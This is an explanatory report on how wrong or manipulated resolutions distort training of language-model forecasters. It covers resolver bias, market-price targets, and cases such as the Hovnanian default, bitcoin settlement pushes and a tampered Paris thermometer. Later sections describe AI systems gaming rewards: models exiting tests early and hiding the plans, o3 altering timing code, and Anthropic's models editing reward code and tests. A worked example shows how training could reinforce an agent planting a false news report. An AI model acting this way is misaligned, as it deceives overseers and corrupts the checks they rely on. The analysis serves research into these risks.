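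Wrong rulings distort forecasts of near-certain events even when the two error rates are equal. With a 5% chance of error in each direction, the best-scoring forecast for an event with a probability of 0.99 is 0.941, so a forecaster learns to allow for about six failures in a hundred instead of one. However certain the event, the best-scoring forecast lies between b and 1 − a, where a is the chance that an event that happened is ruled a "no" and b is the chance that an event that didn't happen is ruled a "yes".

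In a right-or-wrong task, a correct response still has the highest expected reward as long as J is positive, so more training helps. In forecasting, more training moves the policy closer to q, which takes it further from the truth if it starts near p. In the last example, a policy that keeps forecasting 0.99 raises its expected Brier penalty by about 4% and its expected log penalty by about 25%. The log score, which *Future-as-Label* used, therefore pushes a policy harder than the Brier score does to fit the resolver's mistakes.

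A developer could recover the event's probability as (q − b)/J if a and b were known and the same for every question, but they rarely are. In the tests of language models as resolvers, error rates varied widely by subject, and uneven errors can put forecasts in the wrong order. Suppose a resolver misses 2% of events that the press covers well and 50% of obscure ones. The best forecast is then 0.294 for a well-covered event with a probability of 0.30 and 0.25 for an obscure one with a probability of 0.50, so someone using these forecasts to choose the likelier event would choose wrongly.

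For a truly ambiguous question, a and b are undefined until somebody picks a reading. In the question about a diplomatic meeting between Trump and Iran, suppose there is a 10% chance that the two sides meet face to face and a 50% chance that they only talk through a mediator, which the resolver would count as a meeting 60% of the time. The best forecast is 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.40. It would also be 0.40 if the criteria were clear and the meeting had a 40% chance of happening, so a reader can't tell from the forecast how much of the uncertainty is about what counts as a meeting.

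### What one wrong label does

Let f be the forecast in one attempt and f̄ the group's average forecast. With the Brier score and no division by the standard deviation, the advantage of that attempt is

$$A = 2y(f-\bar f) - (f^2 - \overline{f^2}),$$

where y is the label and the last term is the group's average squared forecast. The label appears only in the first part. Changing it from 0 to 1 adds 2(f − f̄) to the advantage, which helps every forecast above the average and hurts every one below it.

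One wrong label reverses the ranking of every attempt at the question. In the earlier table, the forecasts 0.10, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.80 rank from best to worst if the ruling is no, and from worst to best if it is yes. The forecast of 0.40 has a positive advantage under either ruling, so the advantages don't simply change sign, as they did when Plesner and colleagues reversed a whole group.

Over many similar questions, the average label is q instead of p, and the errors add 2(q − p)(f − f̄) to the expected advantage. The reversals on individual questions partly cancel out, but this term remains. If the resolver tends to miss events, q is below p, and the term penalises every forecast above the group's average.

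Standard GRPO could turn a modest bias in the labels into an extreme bias in the forecasts, because its division by the standard deviation pushes forecasts to the top of the scale when the yes rate is above one half and to the bottom when it is below. If 60% of the events in a category occur and the resolver wrongly resolves a fifth of those as no, the yes rate in the labels is 48%. By that pattern, the faulty labels would push forecasts to 0.01, when correct labels would have pushed them to 0.99.

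A developer who tracks only accuracy could miss poorly calibrated probabilities. When Bereket and Leskovec rounded each forecast in their simulation to yes or no, the calibrated and the overconfident versions were both right 75% of the time.

### A resolver that never sees the forecasts

Turtel and colleagues argue in *Future-as-Label* that their resolver's mistakes only add noise, because the resolver never sees the policy's forecasts. This separation does stop the policy from wording its forecasts to trigger mistakes in its favor, the way the arithmetic model did by writing "python".

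It doesn't remove a bias present from the start, such as a tendency to miss events that few newspapers report. The policy can detect a small country's name in the question, and after enough examples it will learn that such questions seldom resolve yes. Turtel and colleagues acknowledge that their automated pipeline may introduce biases or gaps in coverage.

Turtel and colleagues' model improved on the Metaculus questions, but that test would probably not reveal such a bias on obscure events. They suggest that the Metaculus questions may have been easier because they often concern prominent events with broad press coverage. A resolver that works from news articles is least likely to miss these events.

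Training cut the calibration error on the 500 generated questions from 0.173 to 0.060, which is lower than the 0.104 on Metaculus. The model may have learned some of Gemini's habits, but the gap could also arise because the generated questions resemble its training data. Having people resolve a sample of the obscure questions would help to separate the two explanations.

### Questions that drop out

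Discarding an unresolved question avoids a wrong label, but it can still teach the policy a wrong base rate. Suppose 30 of 100 possible events occur. The program can't find an answer for 10 of those 30 or for 2 of the 70 that didn't occur, so it discards those 12 questions. Of the remaining 88, 20 resolve yes, which is 23% instead of 30%. Every remaining label is correct, but a policy trained on them will still forecast too low on average.

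If s₁ is the share of yes questions that the program keeps and s₀ the share of no questions, the proportion of yes answers among those it keeps is

$$\frac{p\,s_1}{p\,s_1 + (1-p)\,s_0}.$$

If questions that resolve yes and questions that resolve no are discarded at the same rate, the probability of yes among the remaining questions is unchanged, even when few of either are kept. The number of discarded questions therefore matters less than whether the two kinds drop out at different rates.

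FutureWorld discarded 35.65% of its questions, or about 178 of 500 a day. Han and colleagues don't report how those would have resolved. If 30% of the remaining 322 resolved yes, the true share of yes outcomes among all 500 could be from 19%, if every discarded question was a no, to 55%, if every one was a yes. Neither extreme is likely, but the remaining labels alone can't narrow the range.

The skew could be toward either yes or no. Late reports of events that happened remove yes answers. Cancellations often remove no answers, since a committee that cancels its Tuesday vote on a bill does not approve it that day. A filter on the resolver's confidence could also skew the answers in either direction, depending on whether the resolver treats an empty search as a confident no or as a reason for doubt.

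A test set that loses questions in the same way will hide the problem, because the policy's forecasts will match the skewed base rate. Waiting longer to look up answers helps because more questions will have resolved. FutureWorld does this for its separate benchmark, where it waits two days instead of one. Training could wait too, since the system already stores each attempt, but the policy would have changed by then and some of the stored attempts would no longer be typical of it.

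### Training on market prices

A developer can avoid waiting for outcomes by training on a prediction market's current price, which is also a far less noisy target than a single outcome. If an event has a probability of 0.30, the average squared distance between that probability and a label of 0 or 1 is 0.21, compared with 0.0025 for a price that is off by five cents. A forecast of 0.30 always gets the best possible score when the target is a price of 30 cents, but when the target is an outcome, the most extreme forecast on the correct side scores best.

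In the Oxford thesis *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) first compared training on real answers with training on random outcomes, using school maths problems with answers between 25 and 75. One version of the training rewarded a small model for getting close to the answer. Another treated the answer as a percentage chance and replaced it with a random 0 or 100, so an answer of 30 became 100 in 30% of cases. A third rewarded only the correct format. After 512 examples, the model's accuracy was about 75% with the real answers, 67.5% with the format reward and, averaged over several runs, 65% with the random outcomes. The gap between the format reward and the random outcomes is too small to show that the random outcomes did harm, but they evidently didn't help.

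Levy then used the prices of the 512 Polymarket markets with the highest volume. Cross-entropy here is a penalty for disagreeing with the market price. Training reduced it from 1.66 to 0.42 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model from 2024, scored 0.62. These scores measure agreement with traders, and Levy didn't check the forecasts against what happened.

Levy's attempt to train models on real outcomes failed, and the models settled on 50% for every question. Levy blames the noise in single outcomes, but the comparison with training on prices isn't clean, because the outcome-trained models had different questions and had to look up old versions of Wikipedia articles. In a note from October 2026, Levy also regrets dividing by the standard deviation and says that this weakens the results for outcome-based training. The division may not explain this failure,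 though, because it tends to push forecasts toward the extremes, not toward 50%. *Future-as-Label* and other projects did train useful forecasters on outcomes, using thousands of questions. Levy's results are weaker evidence that models can't learn from outcomes than that they learn faster from prices.

Prices also have the advantage that traders read the rules. One market in Levy's data was about whether a ceasefire between Israel and Iran would be broken by July 11, and its criteria excluded intercepted missiles. An AI-written summary described missile fire after the ceasefire, some of it intercepted, and concluded that the market must have resolved yes. The trained model relied on the summary and forecast 100%. The market price was 0.6 cents, so training on it would have penalised that forecast heavily.

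But traders are paid according to the ruling, so the price estimates b + Jp, not p. It averages out the luck of a single event but not the mistakes that traders expect the resolver to make. In early June 2026, Yes shares in the market on Strategy's bitcoin sale traded at about 12 cents, after the company had disclosed that it sold in May. Training on prices recorded that week would have taught the policy to give about a 12% chance to something that had already happened.

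A price can also differ from the event's probability when the ruling is predictable. Kalshi's contract on Khamenei paid the last traded price if he died in office. Suppose traders had put a 10% chance on his leaving office alive before the deadline and a 20% chance on his dying in office before then. A fair price x would satisfy x = 0.10 + 0.20x, which gives 12.5 cents. If the policy saw only the market's title, training on that price would teach it to forecast 12.5% for an event with a 30% chance.

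## How rulings and their sources are manipulated

Vague wording and careless lookups can produce wrong labels by accident, but people with money on a question also sometimes manipulate its label. They can change the event, tamper with the instrument that measures it, put pressure on whoever reports it, or win over the resolver. If they change the event, the resolver can apply the criteria correctly and still rule in their favor.

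### A default by arrangement

In 2017 Hovnanian, an American homebuilder, needed to refinance its debts. GSO, the credit arm of the investment firm Blackstone, offered it unusually cheap financing on the condition that it default on one small payment. GSO planned to profit from credit default swaps, which pay out when a borrower defaults. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, in *Solus Alternative Asset Management LP v. GSO Capital Partners L.P. et al* (2018), described how the plan worked:

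1. GSO bought swaps that would pay if Hovnanian defaulted. IFR's *CFTC steps into debate on voluntary defaults* puts the amount of protection at more than $300 million.
2. A Hovnanian subsidiary would buy $26 million of Hovnanian's own bonds.
3. Hovnanian promised not to pay that subsidiary the $1.04 million of interest due on May 1, 2018, although it had the money. Under the standard contract, a missed payment counts once it reaches $1 million. Hovnanian would still pay everyone else who held the same bonds, and the missed sum was too small to put its other debts in default.
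4. Hovnanian would also issue long-term bonds at a low interest rate, which traders would value well below their face value. A swap pays the difference between face value and the price of the borrower's cheapest bond, so these bonds would increase the payout.

For example, if the cheapest bond traded at 60 cents on the dollar, $300 million of protection would pay $120 million. The trigger would be a $1.04 million debt that Hovnanian owed to its own subsidiary.

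Solus, a hedge fund that had sold $260.5 million of protection, sued GSO and Hovnanian for market manipulation. But Solus had also offered Hovnanian cheap financing, under terms that would have penalised the company for any missed payment that triggered the swaps. GSO and Solus were therefore each offering Hovnanian money for the outcome that fund had bet on.

In January 2018 Judge Laura Taylor Swain refused to block the deal, because a court could calculate Solus's losses and award them later. She didn't decide whether the plan was manipulation, and no court ever did. Hovnanian missed the payment in May. At the end of the month the two funds settled, and Hovnanian paid the interest and kept its cheap financing, according to Bloomberg's *Blackstone, Solus Settle Fight Over Hovnanian CDS Trade* (2018). A missed payment counts only after any grace period ends, so the late payment apparently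 prevented an official default.

The tactic also works in reverse. Bloomberg reported that another fund had lent money to the newspaper chain McClatchy in a way that traders believed would reward those who had bet against a default.

Robert Pickel, a former head of the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), testified for Solus that traders need a bright-line rule, and that banning arranged defaults would force the committee that rules on defaults to investigate borrowers' intentions. ISDA, which writes the standard contracts, changed them anyway in July 2019. Under ISDA's *2019 Narrowly Tailored Credit Event Supplement* (2019), a missed payment counts as a default only if it results from, or causes, a deterioration in the borrower's finances. The committee may presume this link unless it has contrary evidence, which keeps ordinary cases quick.

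The supplement lists six signs of an arranged default, and the Hovnanian plan had five of them:

- The default came from an agreement meant to benefit a swap holder.
- The borrower issued cheap new debt as part of the agreement.
- The borrower's other lenders couldn't demand early repayment.
- The borrower had enough cash to pay.
- Only an affiliate went unpaid.

ISDA concedes that the new test may also exclude some honest defaults that have nothing to do with the borrower's finances. It accepted a vaguer criterion because the precise one had let GSO work out exactly how small a default it could arrange. By December 2019, 1,298 parties had signed a protocol that extends the change to existing contracts, according to Creditflux's *Activists sign up to narrowly tailored event protocol* (2019). New contracts on companies include the change automatically, but ISDA (2019) did not apply it to contracts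 on government debt.

If someone had trained a forecaster on whether Hovnanian would miss a payment that spring, the label "yes" would have been correct. The forecaster would still have learned something misleading about homebuilders with enough cash to pay their debts.

### Moving a price in the last ten seconds

The "up" side of Polymarket's five-minute bitcoin contract pays $1 if bitcoin's price at the end of the five minutes is at least as high as at the start. Until August 2026, the ruling depended on single readings of a Chainlink price that combines prices from many exchanges. A trader who held the "up" side could therefore try to win by buying bitcoin just before the end to push the price up.

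Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, looked for such trades on Binance, the largest crypto exchange. They divided each window into thirty ten-second slices and measured the imbalance between buying and selling in each. After the contract launched on February 12, 2026, the imbalance in the last slice was 50% higher, relative to the rest of the window, than before any such contract existed. In the 6% of windows where the odds were still nearly even ten seconds from the end, the jump was about 3.9 times as large as in the others.

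Within ten seconds, about a quarter of the price movement then reversed in the nearly even windows, and a tenth in the rest. A reversal is expected when somebody has pushed the price, but not when it has moved on real news.

Dai and colleagues counted a window as manipulated if the imbalance in its last slice, relative to the window's typical level, was in the top tenth. They found 1,613 such windows over about two months. When the final burst went against a side that traders had given at least a 90% chance of winning, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal windows. In the manipulated windows, 821 wallets made $8.2 million, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million and professional market makers lost $0.6 million. These figures cover only Polymarket, before fees, and exclude whatever the traders gained or lost on the bitcoin itself.

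Both results are weaker evidence than they look. Real news in the last ten seconds would also cause a burst of trading and make the favorite lose, and most of the price movement did not reverse. The 821 wallets counted as "manipulators" because they had made at least $2,000 across five or more manipulated windows, so the group was bound to show a profit in those windows. Some of the 243,000 wallets in the data would have passed that test by luck. The 821 wallets roughly broke even in normal windows, as lucky wallets would.

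Comparing trading under two settlement rules gives more convincing evidence. Bloomberg reported on the study in July 2026, and Polymarket announced a change two weeks later. From August 14, the five-minute contract used average prices over 60 seconds, so a push in the last ten seconds could move the settlement price by only a sixth as much. The excess imbalance in the last slice fell from 30% in the months before the change to 13% after it, and the extra burst in nearly even windows disappeared. Much of the earlier trading was probably connected to the settlement, since a new settlement rule doesn't stop news from arriving.

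Dai and colleagues reject hedging as an innocent explanation for that connection. A market maker who has sold many "up" contracts might buy bitcoin as a hedge, and would have less reason to do so at the last moment under the new rule. But pushes overturned many contracts that were almost decided, when very little was left to hedge. Market makers' positions also built up gradually during the window, while the bitcoin trading came in one burst at the end. The case for manipulation is therefore strong, but the study doesn't prove what any particular trader intended.

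The length of the window mattered too. Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract used the same settlement rule, but its launch raised the final imbalance by only about 7%, and no reversal followed. The price has more time to move well away from its starting point over fifteen minutes, so a small push at the end seldom changes which side wins.

### Heating a thermometer

Polymarket also takes bets on the highest temperature in Paris each day. Mealha's *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win* reports that in early April 2026, Polymarket settled these bets using a single sensor run by the French weather service, Météo-France, near the edge of Charles de Gaulle airport. On the evening of April 6, the sensor's reading rose by 4°C in twelve minutes and crossed 22°C, but other sources showed no such rise.

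The temperature reading jumped again on April 15. It had reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon and was falling when it rose from 16.9 to 21.9°C in twelve minutes. Humidity at the station fell sharply at about the same time. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports these figures and says that bets on the two days totaled about $1.4 million, with more than twice the usual volume on each day.

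NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that one trader bet $119 that the temperature on April 15 would go above about 18°C and made a profit of $21,398, so each share cost about half a cent. The bet was 20 times the trader's usual size. The analytics firm Bubblemaps found that no other station in the area had recorded the spike. For April 6, CNN reported a win of $14,000 and Mealha reported one of almost €30,000, possibly by different traders.

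Tampering is the most likely explanation, but nobody had proved it when these reports appeared in April. Météo-France told DL News that it had filed a complaint with the airport police, citing the sensor data and "physical findings regarding one of our instruments." The police were still investigating. The popular theory that somebody used a battery-powered hair dryer began as speculation on internet forums. Engadget's *Someone allegedly used a hairdryer to rig Polymarket weather bets* reports that the sensor stood on a public road, so this method is at least feasible, and the equipment would have cost very little.

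Polymarket switched to a station at Le Bourget, another Paris airport, on April 19. It did not cancel the earlier bets or refund them.

The rule for these bets named one station that published a number, so nobody could argue about which thermometer counted. But an attacker could learn from the rule exactly which device to heat. FutureWorld's Dallas question names no station, so two honest readers could disagree about the answer. Naming one would prevent this, but an attacker could then change the answer by tampering with a single device. The move to Le Bourget replaced a sensor under suspicion, but the bets still depended on a single sensor.

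An automatic lookup would have stored the false reading without flagging it. A ruling based on it may even have been correct under the rule as written, if the rule asked for the station's highest reading instead of the air temperature. Each possible temperature is a separate yes-or-no question, so one false reading would also add two wrong labels to a training set, a no for the true temperature and a yes for the false one.

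Evidence from outside the criteria exposed the spikes. Ruben Hallali, who runs the weather company HD Rain, was among those who alerted Météo-France. He was watching the station closely because his company certifies insurance policies that pay automatically when the weather meets a stated condition. A program could run similar checks by comparing the station's readings with those from nearby stations or with the humidity, but it would need permission to reject the named source.

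### Threatening a reporter

On March 10, 2026, Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of *The Times of Israel*, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground outside the city of Beit Shemesh and injured nobody. Polymarket had a market on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, with more than $14 million wagered. Its rules excluded missiles that Israel intercepted, even if the debris caused damage. The result could therefore depend on whether a warhead or fragments had landed, and Fabian had reported a missile.

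*Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill* (Fabian, 2026) describes how strangers first wrote politely to ask for a correction, claiming that only fragments had fallen. Fabian answered that the footage showed hundreds of kilograms of explosives detonating, which fragments don't normally cause. Then a screenshot circulated of a fake email in which Fabian agreed that Israel had intercepted the missile and promised a correction. An acquaintance of another journalist admitted to having bet on Polymarket and offered the journalist a share of the winnings for getting Fabian to change the story.

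A man calling himself Haim then threatened Fabian, giving him a series of deadlines and mentioning details about Fabian's parents and siblings. He wrote that his group stood to lose $900,000 and would spend at least as much to "finish" Fabian. He also offered money. Fabian went to the police and published his account.

In an interview in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Fabian admitted that he had briefly considered revising the report, but he left it unchanged. Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts of everyone involved, according to NPR (2026). Most of the details come from Fabian himself, but the bans suggest that Polymarket accepted that some of its customers were responsible. The police were investigating when he published.

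The attempt took the bettors little more than messages and phone calls, and it failed because one person refused to give in. Requiring several news reports would have given only limited protection, because by March 12 an Indian business site was already quoting Fabian's report, and a resolver that counted both would have counted one reporter's judgement twice. The video of the explosion was better evidence because threats could not change it, though a resolver would have had to watch it and know what a warhead looks like.

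With a forged email, bettors who couldn't change the report could still try to convince others that a correction was coming. If the question had gone to a vote, the forgery might have influenced token holders who never contacted Fabian.

### Winning over the resolver

UMA's voters can bet on the questions they decide, so some need no outside persuasion to vote for the answer that pays them. The large token holder who voted Yes on Ukraine's mineral deal may have believed that answer or wanted the money, and no one can tell which from the public voting record.

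An outsider without tokens could try to bribe the voters. In theory this can cost nothing, through a scheme that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, described in 2015. Suppose the briber wants a No, and promises to pay each No voter 0.2% of their stake, but only if Yes wins. A voter on the losing side forfeits 0.1% of their stake, while each winner gains at most about 0.054%. The results for one voter, as percentages of their stake, are then:

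| | If Yes wins | If No wins |
|---|---|---|
| Vote Yes | gain of up to 0.054 | loss of 0.1 |
| Vote No | gain of 0.1 (0.2 from the briber, minus the penalty) | gain of up to 0.054 |

Voting No is better in both columns. If every voter reasons this way, No wins and the briber pays nobody.

The briber also risks little if the scheme fails. If Yes wins, No voters hold at most 35% of the staked tokens, so at a total token value of $46 million, the briber would owe them no more than about $32,000, even if every token were staked. The calculation leaves out some practical obstacles. Voters would have to trust an anonymous promise, large holders might fear for the value of their tokens, and Polymarket could refund traders after an obviously corrupt vote.

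A language model used as a judge can approve some inputs that have no merit, even though it has no bets on the outcome and can't be bribed. A policy trained against such a judge can find these inputs by trial and error, which is one way the exploitable errors that make training collapse can arise.

### Which attacks a trained model could learn

A forecaster trained on settled questions can't change the event, the instrument or the report, because all three were fixed before it made a forecast. But its training labels still reflect other people's manipulation. If the labels come from Polymarket, they include the Paris temperatures as Polymarket settled them.

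Models that can act while a question is open have more opportunities:

| Model in training | Event | Instrument | Report | Resolver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster on settled questions | No | No | No | Only if the resolver reads its answers |
| Forecaster on open questions, able only to search | No | No | No | Only if the resolver reads its answers |
| Trading agent in a live market | Yes, if the outcome is a price its orders can move | Unlikely | No, unless it can also publish | Possibly, by buying voting tokens |
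| Agent that can publish and send messages | Sometimes, by persuading people to act | Only with somebody's help | Yes | Yes |
| Coding agent | Yes, since it produces the outcome | Yes, if it can edit the tests | Yes, if the reward depends on its own summary | Yes, if a model judges its work |

FutureWorld's forecasters, whose only tool is a search engine, belong in the second row.

An attack requires access, but access doesn't guarantee that training will reinforce the attack. Consider a forecasting agent that can post on the internet, and a question about whether a small protest will take place tonight. No protest takes place. In three of four attempts, the agent forecasts 0.10 and does nothing else. In the fourth, it publishes a false report of a protest and forecasts 0.95. If the resolver believes the report, all four attempts get a label of 1. With the negative Brier score as the reward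 and GRPO without division by the standard deviation, the dishonest attempt then has an advantage of +0.61 and each honest attempt has −0.20. If the resolver isn't fooled, the label is 0 and the dishonest attempt has an advantage of −0.67.

With these forecasts, training makes the false report more likely on average if it fools the resolver a little more than half the time. The update raises or lowers the probability of everything written in an attempt, including both the forecast and the lie. Because the attempts share one label, when a lie succeeds, training also penalises the forecasts that were right about the protest.

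The policy has to try pushing the price at least once before training can reinforce it. A model that knows how prediction markets work could reason its way to the idea, but a trading agent rewarded for profit could also find it by chance. If it happens to buy bitcoin near the end of a few windows in which it holds the "up" side, training will favor whatever earned money. An agent can learn this way only in a live market or a simulation whose prices respond to its orders, because it can't move recorded prices.

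### Reward tampering, in theory and in practice

Researchers worried about such behaviour before language models could act as agents. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) examines when an agent would have an instrumental goal of interfering with its own reward, meaning that interfering would help it get more reward. The paper uses causal influence diagrams, which show decisions, facts about the world and rewards as points joined by arrows. If arrows lead from the agent's decision to a sensor reading, and from the reading to the reward, the agent may have an incentive to change the reading.

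Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with the reward function, which turns information into a reward, from tampering with that information. An agent that heated the Paris thermometer or pressured a reporter would be tampering with the information, while one that rewrote its verifier would be tampering with the function. The Hovnanian plan fits neither description, because the committee would have applied an unaltered rule to accurate information. Preventing both kinds of tampering would not have stopped it, so ISDA had to change the rule.

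The paper sets out design principles that together can remove the incentive for both kinds of tampering. One approach to the first kind is to build an agent that evaluates every plan with its current reward function, including any plan to replace that function. Suppose the agent could rewrite the function to give the maximum reward for doing nothing. Doing nothing is still worthless under the current function, so the agent has no incentive to make the change.

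This protection suits a program that chooses its actions by calculating and comparing the rewards of different plans, whereas GRPO makes whatever scored well more likely. If a language model alters its verifier during training and gets a higher reward, the update reinforces the alteration, regardless of how the model would have rated the plan beforehand.

Models have since tampered with rewards in software. OpenAI researchers reported in March 2025 that a reasoning model, while training on coding tasks, had learned to make a program exit early so that it passed without running all the tests. When they penalised the model for revealing such plans in its written reasoning, it learned to cheat without mentioning them. Later that year, METR described a case in which OpenAI's o3, asked to make a program faster, altered the code that measured the time, much as someone might heat a thermometer to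 change its reading.

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether milder cheating would lead a model to tamper with its reward function. They trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded flattery and, later, altering a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. They then gave it a task in which it could edit the code that computed its reward, which it could not do in training. It edited the code in 45 of 32,768 attempts, and in 7 of those it also changed the tests to hide the edit. A comparison model without the earlier training never edited the code in 100,000 attempts. The behaviour was rare, and the researchers had designed the tasks to encourage it.

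All of these models changed files or programs within their reach. A model might also learn to push a bitcoin price, plant a news story or arrange a default if doing so earned an outcome-based reward, but this is conjecture. The bitcoin case would be the easiest to test. A developer could train a trading agent in a simulated market that responds to its orders, then replace the single closing price with a 60-second average and see whether the final burst of trading disappears.

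## Writing criteria that leave less to dispute

Polymarket changed one line of its criteria, replacing a closing price with a 60-second average, and much of the suspicious trading stopped. Many other improvements in wording take about as little effort. Researchers have measured the effects of only a few, so most advice on drafting is based on past disputes.

### The clairvoyance test

Decision analysts check a question for vagueness by imagining a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the past and future but can't guess what the questioner had in mind. The question passes if the clairvoyant could answer it without asking what any of the words mean. The idea comes from Ronald Howard, the Stanford professor who named the field of decision analysis.

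The question about Zelensky's suit fails the clairvoyant test. Even knowing the cut, the fabric and every newspaper's description, the clairvoyant would still have to ask what counts as a suit. The mineral-deal question fails because "agree" could refer to several stages. The title of Kalshi's Khamenei market also fails, because it leaves open whether dying counts as being "out". The test takes about a minute, so a drafter can run it first.

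However, the question about Strategy's bitcoin passes the clairvoyant test. The clairvoyant would know about the sale in May and answer yes. The dispute arose only because the company disclosed the sale a day after the deadline. A drafter therefore also needs to check whether an ordinary person using public sources could find the answer by the time of the ruling.

### A drafting checklist

FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, a guide for the company's customers, gives the example "Will Waymo expand to London?" A press release, a testing permit and a first paying passenger could each count as expansion, and they might come months apart. The guide warns against vague triggers, missing deadlines and paraphrased fine print. It offers no data, but past disputes show the same faults. The checklist below combines its advice with Bosse and colleagues' instructions to their question-writing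 agents and some lessons from those disputes.

1. **Trigger.** Name the act that counts and the near misses that don't. FutureSearch has an example about a US law on self-driving cars, which requires the president to sign a bill and excludes executive orders, agency rules and state laws.
2. **Threshold.** Specify whether the exact figure counts, since "at least 50%" and "more than 50%" give different answers at 50%.
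3. **Source.** Link to the page where the answer will appear, preferably a regular publication. A one-off report from a consultancy may never come out.
4. **Fallback source.** Name a second source and the conditions for using it, such as a delay of more than a week, a change of method, or a reading that nearby instruments contradict by a stated margin. The last condition would have let a resolver reject the sudden jumps at the Paris airport.
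5. **Event deadline.** Give a start, an end and a time zone. Without a start date, somebody may argue that last month's event counts.
6. **Evidence deadline.** Give the last date on which proof can appear, separately from the last date on which the event can happen.
7. **Default rulings.** Decide in advance what happens if the event is postponed, the source disappears or a publisher revises its figure.

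The default affects the best forecast. Suppose a match has a 5% chance of postponement, and the home team has a 60% chance of winning if the match goes ahead. If a postponement counts as a no, the best forecast for a home win is 0.57. If a postponement voids the question, the best forecast is 0.60. Either rule works as long as the forecaster knows which one applies.

Each item also makes the criteria longer, and two clauses may conflict. A fallback source can lead to a new dispute over whether the first source has failed, so the condition for switching should be easy to check.

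### Rewriting the bitcoin question

The short question "Will the company sell any bitcoin by 31 May?" could become the following set of clauses:

| Clause | Dispute it removes |
|---|---|
| "The company" means Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, and every subsidiary in its consolidated accounts. | Whether a subsidiary's sale counts |
| "Sell" means to transfer ownership to an outside party for payment. Loans, collateral and transfers between the company's own wallets don't count. | Whether a large transfer on the blockchain is a sale |
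| "Any" means any amount, even if the company bought more than it sold. | Whether the question is about net sales |
| The trade must take place between May 1 and the end of May 31, 2026, Eastern time. | Which time zone applies, and whether the date of the trade or of the disclosure matters |
| The company's filings with the US securities regulator decide the answer. If it stops filing, a statement on its website does. Blockchain data alone is not enough. | Which evidence prevails in a conflict |
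| Evidence counts if it is public by the end of August 15, 2026, Eastern time. | Whether a disclosure in June comes too late |
| If the evidence gives only a range of dates that crosses either end of the window, the resolver annuls the question. | How to treat a sale reported for "May 26 to June 2" |
| If no qualifying evidence of a sale appears by August 15, the answer is no, and later evidence doesn't reopen it. | How long a no remains provisional |
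| Nobody may add a condition once forecasting has begun. | Whether a later bulletin can change the test |

Under this version, the June 1 filing resolves the question as yes. By August 15, the company should also have published its report for the quarter ending June 30, which could reveal a sale it hadn't announced.

With the long evidence deadline, a no takes eleven weeks to confirm, while a yes can come at any time. If a training program used each ruling as soon as it arrived, all its June labels for questions like this would be yes, so it should hold every label until the deadline. A deadline of June 15 would shorten the wait but miss more sales. In the earlier example, a 0.3 chance of a sale led to a best forecast of 0.18 because only 60% of sales were discovered in time. If a later deadline caught 95% of them, the best forecast would be 0.285.

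These clauses are much easier to write after the dispute than before it. A drafter working in April might well have left out the evidence deadline, as Polymarket apparently did. But most of the clauses would suit any question about what a company does and later discloses, so a developer could reuse them as a template.

### What US regulators ask for

The CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), a rule proposed in June, includes several items on the checklist. It covers event contracts that involve unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war or gaming, which exchanges can't list if the CFTC finds them contrary to the public interest. The CFTC would consider whether the settlement criteria are "clear, objective, and publicly verifiable" and whether the contract identifies the triggering event and how the exchange will determine that it happened. Ambiguous, overly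 complex or misleading criteria would count against a contract, as would the lack of a suitable process for disputes. Exchanges could still choose among data sources.

These are factors to weigh for the listed activities, not requirements for every event contract. Exchanges also have general duties to enforce the terms of their contracts and to list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation. An advisory had already reminded them of the second duty, according to *Game Plan or Game Changer*, a summary by the law firm Katten. A contract that depends on one named thermometer would be clear but vulnerable to manipulation.

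On December 4, 2026, the CFTC approved a final rule that takes effect 60 days after publication. CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026) reports that the agency will weigh the risks of manipulation and inside information against benefits such as hedging, and that a review can take up to 90 days.

Complexity is less of a concern in training. Nine clauses may be too many for someone placing a bet on a phone, but a language model can read them all before every forecast.

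### Giving the policy the same rules as the resolver

Careful criteria can help a policy only if they are in its prompt. FutureWorld attaches descriptions to some of its questions, which the language model that screens the questions can read. Han and colleagues leave these descriptions out of the policy's prompt to avoid giving it extra hints.

They describe this text as background, so leaving it out may remove only context. But a question could pass the screening because its description explains an unclear term, and the policy would then have to infer the term's meaning. The program that looks up the answer also stores the source website and the expected resolution time. If the policy's prompt doesn't include the source, only that program has the information to identify which Dallas thermometer counts.

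Suppose the chance of a high between 84 and 85°F is 50% at one weather station and 20% at another, and the policy has no information about which one the resolver will use. Its best forecast is 0.35. Whichever station the resolver uses, the expected Brier score is 0.0225 worse than if the policy had forecast that station's probability. That is a large loss, given that the whole training run in Thinking Machines' recipe improved the average score by 0.029.

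A developer could split each description, leaving news and statistics that hint at the answer out of the prompt and including definitions, sources and deadlines word for word. FutureSearch considers paraphrased criteria the most common cause of a forecast differing from a market price "for the wrong reason", because a summary tends to drop the exceptions that decide close cases.

### Filtering out bad questions

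Bosse and colleagues started with 2,500 pieces of text, mostly news articles, and had agents turn them into 14,073 draft questions. After filtering and removing duplicates, they kept 1,499, or about one in nine. Separate agents judged whether each draft was worth forecasting, whether it was ambiguous and whether another agent could resolve it.

The ambiguity check resembles the clairvoyance test. The agent looks for undefined terms, missing time zones, imprecise thresholds and technicalities that could lead to a ruling against the spirit of the question. It also estimates whether ten people who read the question and the source would broadly agree on the outcome. Only drafts graded "great", the top grade, pass.

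The resolvability check covers what the clairvoyance test leaves out by requiring the agent to open the source, confirm that the relevant section or column exists, and report the current value if there is one. If the agent can't reach the page, a future resolver probably won't be able to either. A draft passes only if the agent is more than 95% confident that another agent could resolve it.

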